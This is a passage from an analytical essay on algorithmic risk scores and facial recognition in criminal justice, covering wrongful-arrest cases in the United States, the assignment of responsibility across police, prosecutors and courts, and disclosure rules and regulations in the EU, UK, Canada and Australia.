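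The rule also has a drawback. The New York judges made some of their worst mistakes with high-risk defendants on minor charges, and a high score could have alerted them to the risk. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those they released on the algorithm's advice. These findings are consistent with the result from Dane County, where the best rule for showing scores was to show the judge only high ones.

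That drawback seems acceptable for missed court dates, because a reminder or a ride to court may solve the problem without jail. It is harder to accept for serious violence, but the prosecutor can still present the facts behind a high score at the hearing, such as two earlier assaults. The defendant can dispute an assault charge on his record much more easily than a score of 6 out of 6.

### More deference or less

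The case for following algorithms more closely rests mostly on judges' weaknesses. In Harris County, individual magistrates made the same decision in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which Manchanda and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. A formula would at least treat two people with the same record alike, and anyone could inspect it. If the figures from the mid-Atlantic city are right, following a formula would also let a court release the same number of people with less misconduct.

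Supporters of algorithms can also argue that the Dane County trial tested an unusually weak use of one. The judge could ignore the recommendation and often did, and the cut-off was harsh. A better cut-off and a stronger presumption in favour of releasing low-risk people might have produced a real gain.

But much of the evidence against judges depends on outcomes that police help to produce. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that rearrest data reflect racial disparities in policing as well as people's behaviour. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests on their records and more arrests after release. An algorithm that predicts these arrests will look accurate even if people elsewhere commit just as many crimes.

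Bias in the data is less of a concern for missed court dates, which courts record themselves. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so biased arrest data can't fully explain the poor performance of the city's judges. That bias is still a good reason not to treat a predicted arrest as a predicted crime.

Strict deference to the score would also prevent the better judges from using what they know. Louisiana's parole law imposes this kind of deference by refusing a hearing to anyone whose score is too high. A person still has to notice when the record belongs to someone else, or when a warrant in the file was cancelled years ago.

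The two sides may disagree less about release than they appear to. For a defendant with a low score, a presumption of release would reduce the differences between judges, and a judge could still depart from it if the prosecutor proved a specific danger. For a defendant with a high score, the judge still has to decide whether the evidence about that person meets the legal standard for detention, although the algorithm may well rank people by risk better than she does.

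## Assigning responsibility at each stage

A judge at a bail hearing relies on papers that other people prepared. By then, an agency has chosen the software, an operator may have run a search, and a detective has decided what to put in the file. If each of them assumes that somebody else checked the result, a wrong match can reach the judge without anyone having checked it. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring a check at each of these stages and naming one person responsible for it.

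### Who answers for what

The table below covers nine roles. It combines the safeguards for earlier stages with what people in recent American cases could and could not do. No law prescribes all of it.

| Role | Decision | Record to leave | Power to stop the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the system is for, and where nobody should use it | Test results, error rates and changes between versions | Withdraw a faulty version |
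| Vendor | Whom to sell to, and on what terms | The contract, and every fault it told the buyer about | Suspend a customer's access |
| Purchasing agency | Whether to use the system, and what each output may trigger | Written policy, local tests and training records | Switch the system off |
| Operator | Whether the input is good enough, and whether to pass on the result | The picture searched, all the candidates and the reason for choosing one | Report no result, or cancel an alert and confirm that everyone knows |
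| Investigating officer | Whether independent evidence supports the output | Every check, including those that found nothing | Make no arrest, or ask a court to withdraw a warrant |
| Supervisor | Whether the evidence meets the agency's own rule | Signed reasons | Send the case back |
| Prosecutor | Whether to seek a warrant, and whether to charge | How police found the suspect, and what evidence the prosecutor read | Refuse or drop the case |
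| Judge | Whether the legal standard for a warrant or detention is met | Reasons that refer to facts about the person | Refuse the warrant or order release |
| Jailer | Whether this is the person the order names, and whether the order is still valid | Identity check, expiry date, and any claim of mistaken identity | Usually only to alert the prosecutor and the court |

One company often both develops and sells the software. In a small police force, one person may also have several roles, but the officer who wants an arrest should not be the supervisor who approves it.

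The records matter because someone may need them years later. Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail in Missouri over an attack on a security guard. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, police had searched with a blurred picture of a masked man, although the facial recognition system's manual warned that pictures had to be high quality. The guard had a brain injury and remembered little. At the line-up he first leaned towards another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to consider complexion and clothing. A body camera recorded this. After the defence obtained the recording, a judge excluded the identification in February 2024, and the charges ended the next month.

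Gatlin has since added Amazon Web Services, which he says supplied the face recognition, to his lawsuit. The company replied that its terms forbid police from using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it doesn't know what the St. Louis police did because it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement. A ban in the terms of service does little if nobody can notice a breach, though few people would want Amazon reading police files. A vendor could at least require each police customer to state its purpose in the contract, and turn off face comparison for those with no permitted use.

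### The casino match in Reno

In September 2023, security guards stopped Jason Killinger as he was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino's software had matched him, reportedly with 100% certainty, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents that showed a different name from the banned man's, including a photo driving licence that met federal security standards.

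Richard Jager, the police officer who came, was new to the job. He phoned his sergeant, Carl DeSantis, about the conflict between the match and the papers. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that police could identify him by his fingerprints. Jager suspected that Killinger had the licence because he had conspired with somebody at the state's motor vehicle department.

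A rough calculation suggests how much weight the licence should have carried. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director testified that about 10% of alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure close to 50%. On the director's figure, the odds that an alert is right are 9 to 1. If one banned man in a hundred carries convincing papers in another name, and nearly every innocent man carries papers in his own, the licence cuts those odds to about 0.09 to 1, which is about an 8% chance that Killinger was the banned man. On the guard's figure, the chance was about 1%.

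Everyone involved could point to another check. The casino left the arrest to the police. Jager relied on the casino's software and on his sergeant, and DeSantis relied on fingerprints that officers would take only after the arrest. The city had no policy on face recognition. Jager testified that the custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses and said he had made such arrests as many as hundreds of times.

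A lawyer in the city prosecutor's office eventually checked whether Killinger was the banned man, could not confirm it, and referred the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body camera footage of the banned man receiving his trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. According to court records, her superiors ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. If that is right, the department kept its own reviewer's finding out of the file.

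### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged an unarmed 16-year-old student who had been eating a bag of crisps. The principal's letter to families said that the school district's safety staff had reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who reportedly had not realised it was cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him.

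Afterwards the vendor, Omnilert, said the process had functioned as intended. The superintendent said the software had worked as it should, since it had raised an alert for people to review. The police said their officers had responded to the information they had. All three statements may be true, because the failure happened between the review and the call, and none of the three parties was responsible for making sure the cancellation reached everyone who had seen the alert.

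A district could give that job to the reviewer, who would keep the case open until each recipient confirmed that it was over. It could also send raw alerts only to the reviewers, who would pass on the real ones. This would slow the response to an actual gunman by the length of the review, so a district might reasonably prefer to alert everyone at once. In that case, the principal needs a way to reach the reviewers that is as quick as calling the police.

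### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the last person who handled the case. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. She argued that a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system he only partly controlled, and that this protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

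Jager testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility and that the arrest should never have happened, because nothing corroborated the match. An agency could use an admission like this to treat a wrongful arrest as one man's mistake.

The mistake was arguably Jager's. An arresting officer has a legal duty to establish probable cause, and Jager had the licence in his hand. The offence, entering a casino after being banned for sleeping, was not urgent. A pilot whose autopilot fails has only seconds to react, but Jager had time to phone his sergeant, and he could have asked the casino or the police for pictures of the banned man.

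I find the reply convincing about Jager but not about the conclusion people may draw from it.

 

He shares the blame with DeSantis, who had more experience and told him to go ahead, and with the city, which let officers routinely make such arrests without training them in how often the software was wrong.

Elish's description fits the officers at Kenwood better. They had a report of a gun from a colleague at the school and had not been told that reviewers had cancelled the alert. They still chose how to approach the student and whether to handcuff him, so they are responsible for those choices.

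It is fair to hold someone responsible for a check if it was her job, she had a practical way to do it, and she could act on the result. An agency can apply this test to every row of the table before it starts using a system. A supervisor who has two minutes for each case and no access to the file has no practical way to check it, so her signature mainly makes her share the blame for any error.

### Knowing about the error without the power to stop it

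Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit in February 2023 went through more approvals than Killinger's. The facts come from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Detective LaShauntia Oliver was looking for a woman who seemed to have helped a carjacker. A face search on petrol station footage returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to Woodruff, and the court found no evidence of how he did it. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked Woodruff from a line-up that used an eight-year-old photograph of her. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

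Six officials besides Oliver had therefore approved a step. If each had checked the match independently and caught half of all errors, fewer than 2% of errors would have got past all six. If only the first had really compared the faces, and the other five, trusting him, had each caught 5% of what remained, about 39% of all errors would have got through (0.5 × 0.95^5).

Oliver saw the mistake as soon as she met Woodruff, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was not. Oliver said that a superior told her not to press Woodruff too hard, and that the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was above her level because there was a valid warrant. She phoned the prosecutor's office but reached nobody. At the hearing that day she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person, and the magistrate answered that a prosecutor or judge would have to dismiss the warrant.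 Woodruff went home that evening on a bond that required no payment, and then to hospital with contractions. Oliver testified that she told the prosecutor the next morning, but the charges lasted until 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

Before the arrest, Oliver had ways to find the error. Woodruff lived fifteen minutes away, and her criminal record listed an arm tattoo that Oliver could not see on the woman in the footage. After the arrest, Oliver knew Woodruff was the wrong person but lacked the authority to act on it. A prosecutor on call at all hours, required to answer a report of mistaken identity within an hour or two, would have provided that authority.

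Jailers have even less power. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), Texas police had arrested a man on a warrant meant for his brother, who had used his name. The sheriff's office held him for several days before comparing him with a photograph on file. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not require a sheriff to investigate every claim of innocence, but it left open the possibility that a much longer detention despite repeated protests could be unlawful. The ruling sets a minimum, and an agency can easily exceed it by having the jail compare each new arrival with the photograph and description in the file on the first day.

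### What the judge gets to see

A judge can stop a weak case only if the documents submitted reveal the weakness. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief in support of the defendant, alleges that a detective had been warned that a face search result was only a lead. His search warrant application did not mention the software and said that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office where agencies share intelligence. A judge who read that would have had little reason to ask about error rates.

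In the autumn of 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped a driver at more than 100 miles an hour and reported a smell of alcohol and other signs of drunkenness. His report ended with a statement that an AI tool had helped to write it. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the driver because he could not tell which parts the AI had written, and the trooper's original account was not in the papers. The police agency said that officers must check drafts against recordings and that supervisors must review them, according to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*, but Fenzel had no record that would let him verify that they had done so. Prosecutors still pursued the charges, and the driver reportedly missed his next hearing.

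The two cases suggest that officers have an incentive to hide their use of software, since the trooper who disclosed it lost his suspect and the detective who allegedly hid it got his warrant. Courts could remove this incentive by requiring every application to disclose the software and include the material it used. Under that rule, the trooper could have attached his recording or his own notes.

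### Suing the officer

Americans can sue for damages under a federal law known as Section 1983 when an official violates their constitutional rights. Judges are immune from such suits for their rulings, and prosecutors for their decisions to charge, which in practice leaves the police and the city as defendants.

Officers have a narrower protection called qualified immunity. To overcome it, the person suing has to show that the officer violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts that would have warned the officer, though they make an exception for obviously unlawful conduct. Supporters think it is unfair to hold officers liable for misjudging unsettled law. But the first people harmed by a new technology may lose because nobody has won a similar case before them.

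The officer generally has another defence if a magistrate approved a warrant for the arrest, unless she made false statements or left out facts, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. In that case, the court removes the false statements, adds the missing facts, and decides whether the corrected application would still establish probable cause.

Approvals from other people can help an officer defend against a lawsuit. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Supreme Court counted review by a superior and a prosecutor as a sign that officers had acted reasonably. An agency that requires more signatures without more actual review may therefore leave an innocent person unable to sue anyone successfully.

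In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, denied immunity to Detective Ryan Kilmer in a case over a face recognition match. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, gives the fullest account. In August 2024, a man with a fake Texas licence tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Kilmer ran the man's face through recognition software, which returned a police photograph and a Facebook profile under another name. He decided that the man was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In his complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that it matched the video, but he did not mention face recognition.

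Police in Florida arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before he got bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska. Kilmer's department had warned him in its policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Without the line about investigative tools and the matching photographs, Kilmer's complaint described a crime but connected nobody to it. Meredith found that earlier rulings against unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements were enough warning, and added that the case was obvious even without them. He compared Kilmer to a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling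 toy, about each passer-by and requests a warrant when it gives a positive answer. Meredith conceded that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, but his point was about trusting it without any check.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing. At this stage the judge had to accept Osorio's version of the facts, and Kilmer could still get immunity if the evidence shows otherwise. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

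Woodruff lost her case against Oliver in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy found no sign that Oliver knew of the pregnancy or the age of the line-up photograph when she applied for the warrant. Leaving out the tattoo may have been negligent but was not reckless, because a tattoo could be small or hidden by clothing. Oliver also had no legal duty to keep investigating when she knew of nothing that cleared Woodruff. Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but found the arguments against them unworkable under current law.

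Levy did not decide whether the face match had tainted the line-up. The American Civil Liberties Union had argued that it had, and Levy found the argument compelling, but Woodruff's side expressly declined to adopt it. In a footnote, Levy wrote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because she had no warning from earlier cases.

Kentucky and Michigan share a federal appeals court, so the two rulings conflict somewhat over how much warning an officer needs. The evidence in the cases also differs. Oliver had a victim who had spent hours with the suspect and picked Woodruff's photograph, whereas Kilmer, on Osorio's account, had only the software and his own comparison of two faces that looked different. A detective who adds a line-up to a match may be safe from a lawsuit even if the line-up adds little evidence. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal, according to Insurance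 Journal (2025).

### Suing the city

A city does not have qualified immunity, but it is not liable just because it employs an officer who broke the law. The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that the city's own policy or custom must have caused the violation. Poor training can count as a policy, but under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) the person suing must prove deliberate indifference, roughly that the city knew its officers were likely to violate people's rights and did nothing. Proving this usually requires a pattern of similar violations.

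Killinger's case could test how this applies to face recognition. In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du let him add the city to his suit, and his lawyers later asked her to find the city liable without a jury trial. They can point to the lack of any policy and to Jager's evidence that such arrests were routine. Their policing expert also argues that arresting the right man would have broken Nevada law.

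The city could respond that a breach of state law doesn't by itself violate the federal Constitution. If most of the earlier arrests were of people the casino really had banned, they might not form a pattern of wrongful arrests. The former guard's claim that half the alerts were false is evidence of what casino staff knew, but not necessarily of what the police knew. However, a city that never asked about the error rate is poorly placed to argue that it didn't know.

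The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* records that Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested over stolen watches, sued the city, its police chief and the detective. He alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omission and that the city had no policy on face recognition, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city paid $300,000 and accepted new rules for its detectives. Woodruff's suit against the city ended by agreement in November 2024, leaving Oliver as the only defendant when the judge ruled. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that Robert Dillon is suing both the city and individual officers, and Angela Lipps has done the same in Fargo.

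Even when an officer loses a lawsuit, the employer nearly always pays. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that officers in large American jurisdictions paid about 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs won in civil rights cases. Suits against officers may still change how a city behaves, because the money comes from its budget. But settlements come years later, so a city that relies on them is slow to learn that its officers need training.

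### Duties in statutes and official rules

Lawmakers can assign duties before anyone is harmed. The main European, British and US federal rules differ in whom they bind, and one important European duty does not apply yet.

| Rule | Main duty | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU police data directive, Article 11 | No harmful decision based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises it with safeguards | In force through national laws, which were due in 2018 |
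| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Agencies that use high-risk systems must appoint competent overseers, keep logs and monitor the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | In force for the police since February 2026 |
| US memo M-25-21 | Testing, impact assessment, human oversight and appeals for high-impact AI | In force for federal agencies, with minimum practices due by April 2026 |

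Article 26 is the most detailed. An agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it. It must also make sure the data it enters suit the system's purpose, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An agency that has reason to think the system poses a serious risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Together with Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 covers several rows of the table.

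It also has a special rule for systems that identify people from recordings after the event. Police who use one to search for a particular suspect need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence, which would cover many ordinary searches for an unknown burglar. But they may never rely solely on the system's output for a decision that harms someone legally.

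Article 11 of the police directive concerns decisions made without a human, so a detective who looks at a match and then signs an arrest form may satisfy it. Article 26 instead concerns decisions made without other evidence, which the detective's signature does not provide, so it is closer to Meredith's rule in Kentucky. Neither would clearly have prevented Woodruff's arrest, because the police also had a line-up.

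The AI Act's rule for live face recognition has applied since February 2025, but the postponement delays the equivalent rule for recordings, which police use in cases like most of those above, until December 2027. Older systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, European police are bound mainly by Article 11 and their national law. Each member state will also decide how far it can fine its own public bodies for breaking the Act.

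UK police used to need legal authority for any significant decision that software made alone. The 2025 Act now generally allows such decisions if the force provides safeguards, including human review on request. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, which include biometric data used to identify someone, so a fully automated decision based on a face match needs explicit consent or legal authority. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve the software's output without considering it should not be enough to avoid these rules.

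Memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these practices, unless its chief AI officer waives a practice by finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The memo creates no right that a detained person could enforce in court, and it doesn't bind local forces, so it would not have applied to the police in Reno, Florence or Baltimore County.

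Those forces depend on state law and their own policies. A model face recognition policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. That provision can't block a federal lawsuit, and in Osorio's case the judge used the Florence department's policy as evidence that the detective knew better. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. The bill would put the duty into state law instead of leaving it to each department.

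## Informing the detained person and getting a prompt review

A detained person usually knows something that nobody else in the case has checked, such as where she was on the day of the crime. So when an error gets past the operator, the detective and the judge, she or her lawyer often finds it. Angela Lipps's lawyer cleared her with bank records that any detective could have requested. But a detained person can use what she knows only if the police tell her what they think she did and how they got her name.

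Suppose a woman in jail hears only that "investigators identified her". Her lawyer may assume that a witness identified her, and spend his few hours on the case looking into the witness. If he knows that software matched her to a picture of the thief, he can ask for the picture and may see right away that the thief is twenty years younger than she is.

Fair Trials' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, a policy paper from a criminal justice watchdog, recommends notifying defendants whenever an AI system may have influenced a decision about them, from the investigation to the sentence. A layperson should be able to understand the explanation without an expert. For the invented burglary search, police could hand over a notice like this on arrest:

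> We found your name by comparing a picture from a security camera with 10 million police photographs. The software returned you and nine other people. Most people it returns in searches like this are innocent. Your lawyer can see the picture and the list today, and a judge will hear you tomorrow at 10 a.m. If you were somewhere else on 3 May, you can tell your lawyer who or what can confirm it.

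The last sentence mentions the lawyer rather than the police because an innocent person who misremembers a date can make herself look guilty.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

American courts have not always required even this much. The best-known case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

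The company behind COMPAS treated the tool's weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't tell whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because he had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any of the answers.

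The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weights secret;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies suggest that it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
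- agencies have to keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

Checking the answers helps, since a clerk can easily enter 12 arrests instead of 2. But it would not have exposed the error in OXREC, the Dutch tool with the swapped formulas. A suspect could have confirmed all thirteen facts on his form and still received the wrong score, because only someone with the formula could have noticed the error.

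The warnings also give the judge little to act on. If she reads that "some studies" raise questions about bias, she doesn't know whether to treat a score of 9 as a 7 or to ignore it. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter on the case, argues that a judge who can't see the reasons for a prediction can't give it the right weight, however carefully she supervises the tool. COMPAS, for example, relies largely on criminal history, so a judge who has already counted a man's record against him may count it again through the score. Unless she knows how much weight the tool gives to that history, she can't tell how much of the score to discount.

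Judges also listen to probation officers, whose hunches nobody can inspect either, and the chapter acknowledges that simple formulas have often predicted better than experts. But a lawyer can question a probation officer in court about why she thinks his client is dangerous.

### Tools nobody had tested on Indigenous prisoners

Canada's highest court put more of the burden on the agency. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The vote was seven to two, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological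 risk assessment tools* (2018).

Ewert only had to show that the service knew of the concern about the tools and kept using them without checking them. He did not have to prove that they had overstated his own risk. Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS locally either, but the court there only required a warning to accompany its scores.

Ewert's victory was slow and partial. The judges declared that the service had broken the law, but they did not order a new risk assessment or release him. According to the Yellowhead Institute, the service promised in 2005 to review its tools, and two courts relied on that promise when they dismissed his case in 2007. The service never completed the review. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, writes that the scores could affect Ewert's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted leave throughout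 that time.

The ruling has not settled other prisoners' claims. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to let Indigenous women bring a class action over inflated risk ratings, but it allowed the lead plaintiff to rewrite her claim (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*).

### What New Jersey prosecutors must disclose

New Jersey's courts have gone furthest on face searches. *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*, which the state's Appellate Division decided in 2023, arose from a shop robbery in November 2019 in which the robber hit an employee with his gun. Detectives sent a still from the camera footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, where an officer took his own still and offered Arteaga as a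 "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then picked Arteaga from photo line-ups.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. Prosecutors gave them two, including the top ten candidates with their scores, and the trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the New York police were a separate agency, and that the software had only supplied a photograph while the witnesses had provided the grounds for arrest.

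The appeal judges reversed the lower court's decision. The New York police had run the search for New Jersey's prosecutors, so the prosecutors had to obtain the information. The judges also recognized that the software's reliability affects the line-up, because a line-up built around a wrong match doesn't include the culprit. They still allowed the jury to hear about the two identifications.

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed this rule in *State v. Tybear Miles*. An informant who had not seen a murder in Jersey City recognised a man in footage from two blocks away and gave police his Instagram name. An officer searched with the profile picture and reported "a positive match" to Tybear Miles. One printout ranked Miles eighth out of ten, while another had five pictures of him in the first five places. No witness had identified him as the gunman, and the State Police could find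 no record of the search.

The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a fixed checklist, but held that prosecutors must disclose which tools they used and how they used them. It expects this disclosure to be the minimum in most cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that face recognition was otherwise largely unregulated in the state.

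| Information | What the defence can do with it | After *Miles* |
|---|---|---|
| Software name, version and known error rates | Find test results for that version | Prosecutors must disclose it |
| Database details, and the operator's name and training | Estimate the number of false matches, and question the operator | Prosecutors must disclose it |
| Original picture and every edited copy | See whether someone altered the face before the search | Prosecutors must disclose it |
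| Candidates, with ranks and scores | Look for another suspect | Prosecutors had already supplied part of it |
| Source code and other trade secrets | Look for faults in the design | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |

The candidate list is perhaps the most useful row. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the case, explained that police may set the threshold low so that the list is always full. A lawyer who reads only "a positive match" can't tell whether his client was the one strong result or one of ten weak ones.

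Losing the source code may matter less than it seems. Modern face recognition programs learn from huge numbers of pictures, so an expert can learn little from their code about why they matched two particular faces. Miles's lawyer told the court that he didn't know whether the code would help. An expert would probably learn more by running the same search again with a different still. In Arteaga's case, that could have shown whether New York's match depended on the officer's choice of still.

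The larger problem is delay. The trial judge in *Miles* ordered disclosure in October 2024, according to NACDL's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2025), and the Supreme Court ruled 20 months later. The cover of the Public Defender's brief (Lerer, 2025) notes that Miles was in custody. Arteaga won his appeal three and a half years after the robbery, and Route Fifty covered the win under the title *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). Police have the picture and the candidate list on the day they run a search, so they could attach both to the arrest papers without waiting for a court order.

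### Reasons for secrecy

Vendors worry that disclosing their formula would let a competitor copy it. New Jersey courts decide whether to allow secrecy using a test from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case about DNA software. Whoever wants secrecy must first show a good reason for it. The defendant must then show a particular need for the material. The judge considers how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether a protective order could keep the secret within the defence team.

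This seems fairer than Wisconsin's approach because somebody has to justify the secrecy in each case. But a defendant may have to see the material to find out whether he needs it, and many defendants can't afford an expert. A court can avoid the dispute by choosing a tool with no secret parts. For instance, the weights of the Public Safety Assessment are public.

In *Miles*, police and prosecutors argued that face recognition was only an investigative tool, that they wouldn't mention it at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, wrote in its brief that the software had played only a minimal role. The Attorney General also opposed disclosing how the software works, but conceded that basic facts about a search are easy to produce and more likely to help a defendant.

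The argument has some force in Miles's case, because the police already had a nickname, an Instagram account and an ex-girlfriend's address. It would be much weaker in a case like Lipps's, where the software supplied the name. The court answered that police had chosen to use the software, and that Miles was entitled to challenge how they had investigated him.

The other candidates also have an interest in secrecy. An innocent man who ranked third would probably not want a murder suspect to have his name and photograph. A judge can protect him by letting only the defence lawyer see the list.

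### Arrested in one state for a crime in another

A quick hearing can still fail if the judge is not allowed to consider the error. In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked Kimberlee Williams's identity and found warrants for her arrest in Maryland, where a woman had taken thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts. Williams had never been to Maryland. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, which represents her, write that a bank investigator had emailed the thief's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties.

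The 48-hour rule did not help Williams, because it doesn't cover arrests on a warrant. A judge in Oklahoma could have reviewed her detention, but under *Michigan v. Doran* (1978) that review is narrow once the governor has agreed to hand a suspect over. The judge may check only four things: whether the papers are in order, whether the other state has charged the suspect with a crime, whether she is the person named in the request, and whether she is a fugitive. Williams was the person named, so it was left to Maryland to decide whether it had named the right woman.

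The fourth question allows an alibi to defeat extradition, because a fugitive in this context is someone who was in the other state when the crime took place and then left. But in *South Carolina v. Bailey* (1933) the Supreme Court required suspects to prove their absence beyond reasonable doubt. Williams had social media posts tagged with locations in Oklahoma from the period of the thefts. Those posts should have convinced a detective, but a prosecutor could object that somebody else had posted them.

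The process is also slow. Most states have adopted the Uniform Criminal Extradition Act, under which a judge can hold a suspect for 30 days to wait for the governor's warrant, and then for up to 60 more. The suspect can ask for bail but may not be able to afford it. She can also give up her right to contest extradition and travel sooner, but then she has to prove her alibi far from her family and her papers.

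### Australia's hidden security rating

Immigration detainees often get less review than criminal suspects. Australian law generally requires officials to detain a non-citizen who has no visa, so no judge first decides whether detention is necessary. The High Court ruled in November 2023 that the government can't keep holding someone it has no real prospect of deporting. At the end of that year, 872 people were in detention facilities, and the average stay was 625 days, according to Australia's Law Society Journal.

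The Security Risk Assessment Tool rates each detainee as a low, medium, high or extreme risk for escape or violence. The rating affects whether guards accompany a detainee to medical appointments and whether they restrain him, but it doesn't determine whether he stays in detention. The authorities don't tell him his rating.

He would have good reason to ask, because the tool counts every incident involving a detainee, even if he was the alleged victim. A man whom other detainees attacked three times could therefore have three violent incidents on his record and be taken to the doctor in handcuffs. Loomis could at least read the answers used to calculate his score.

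Security is a real concern for guards in Australian immigration detention, since 777 of the 872 detainees had a criminal history. The Australian Border Force denies that it uses automated decision-making there. It says the tool takes account of each person's age, frailty and behaviour, and that staff review the ratings regularly. But an official who reviews a rating using the same list of incidents will probably repeat any mistake in it. Daniel Ghezelbash, a refugee law scholar, told the journal that challenging a decision becomes "close to impossible" for people who don't know what the decision was or what evidence it was based on. The authorities could show each detainee their rating and the incidents behind it, and leave out the names of informants.

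### Two deadlines

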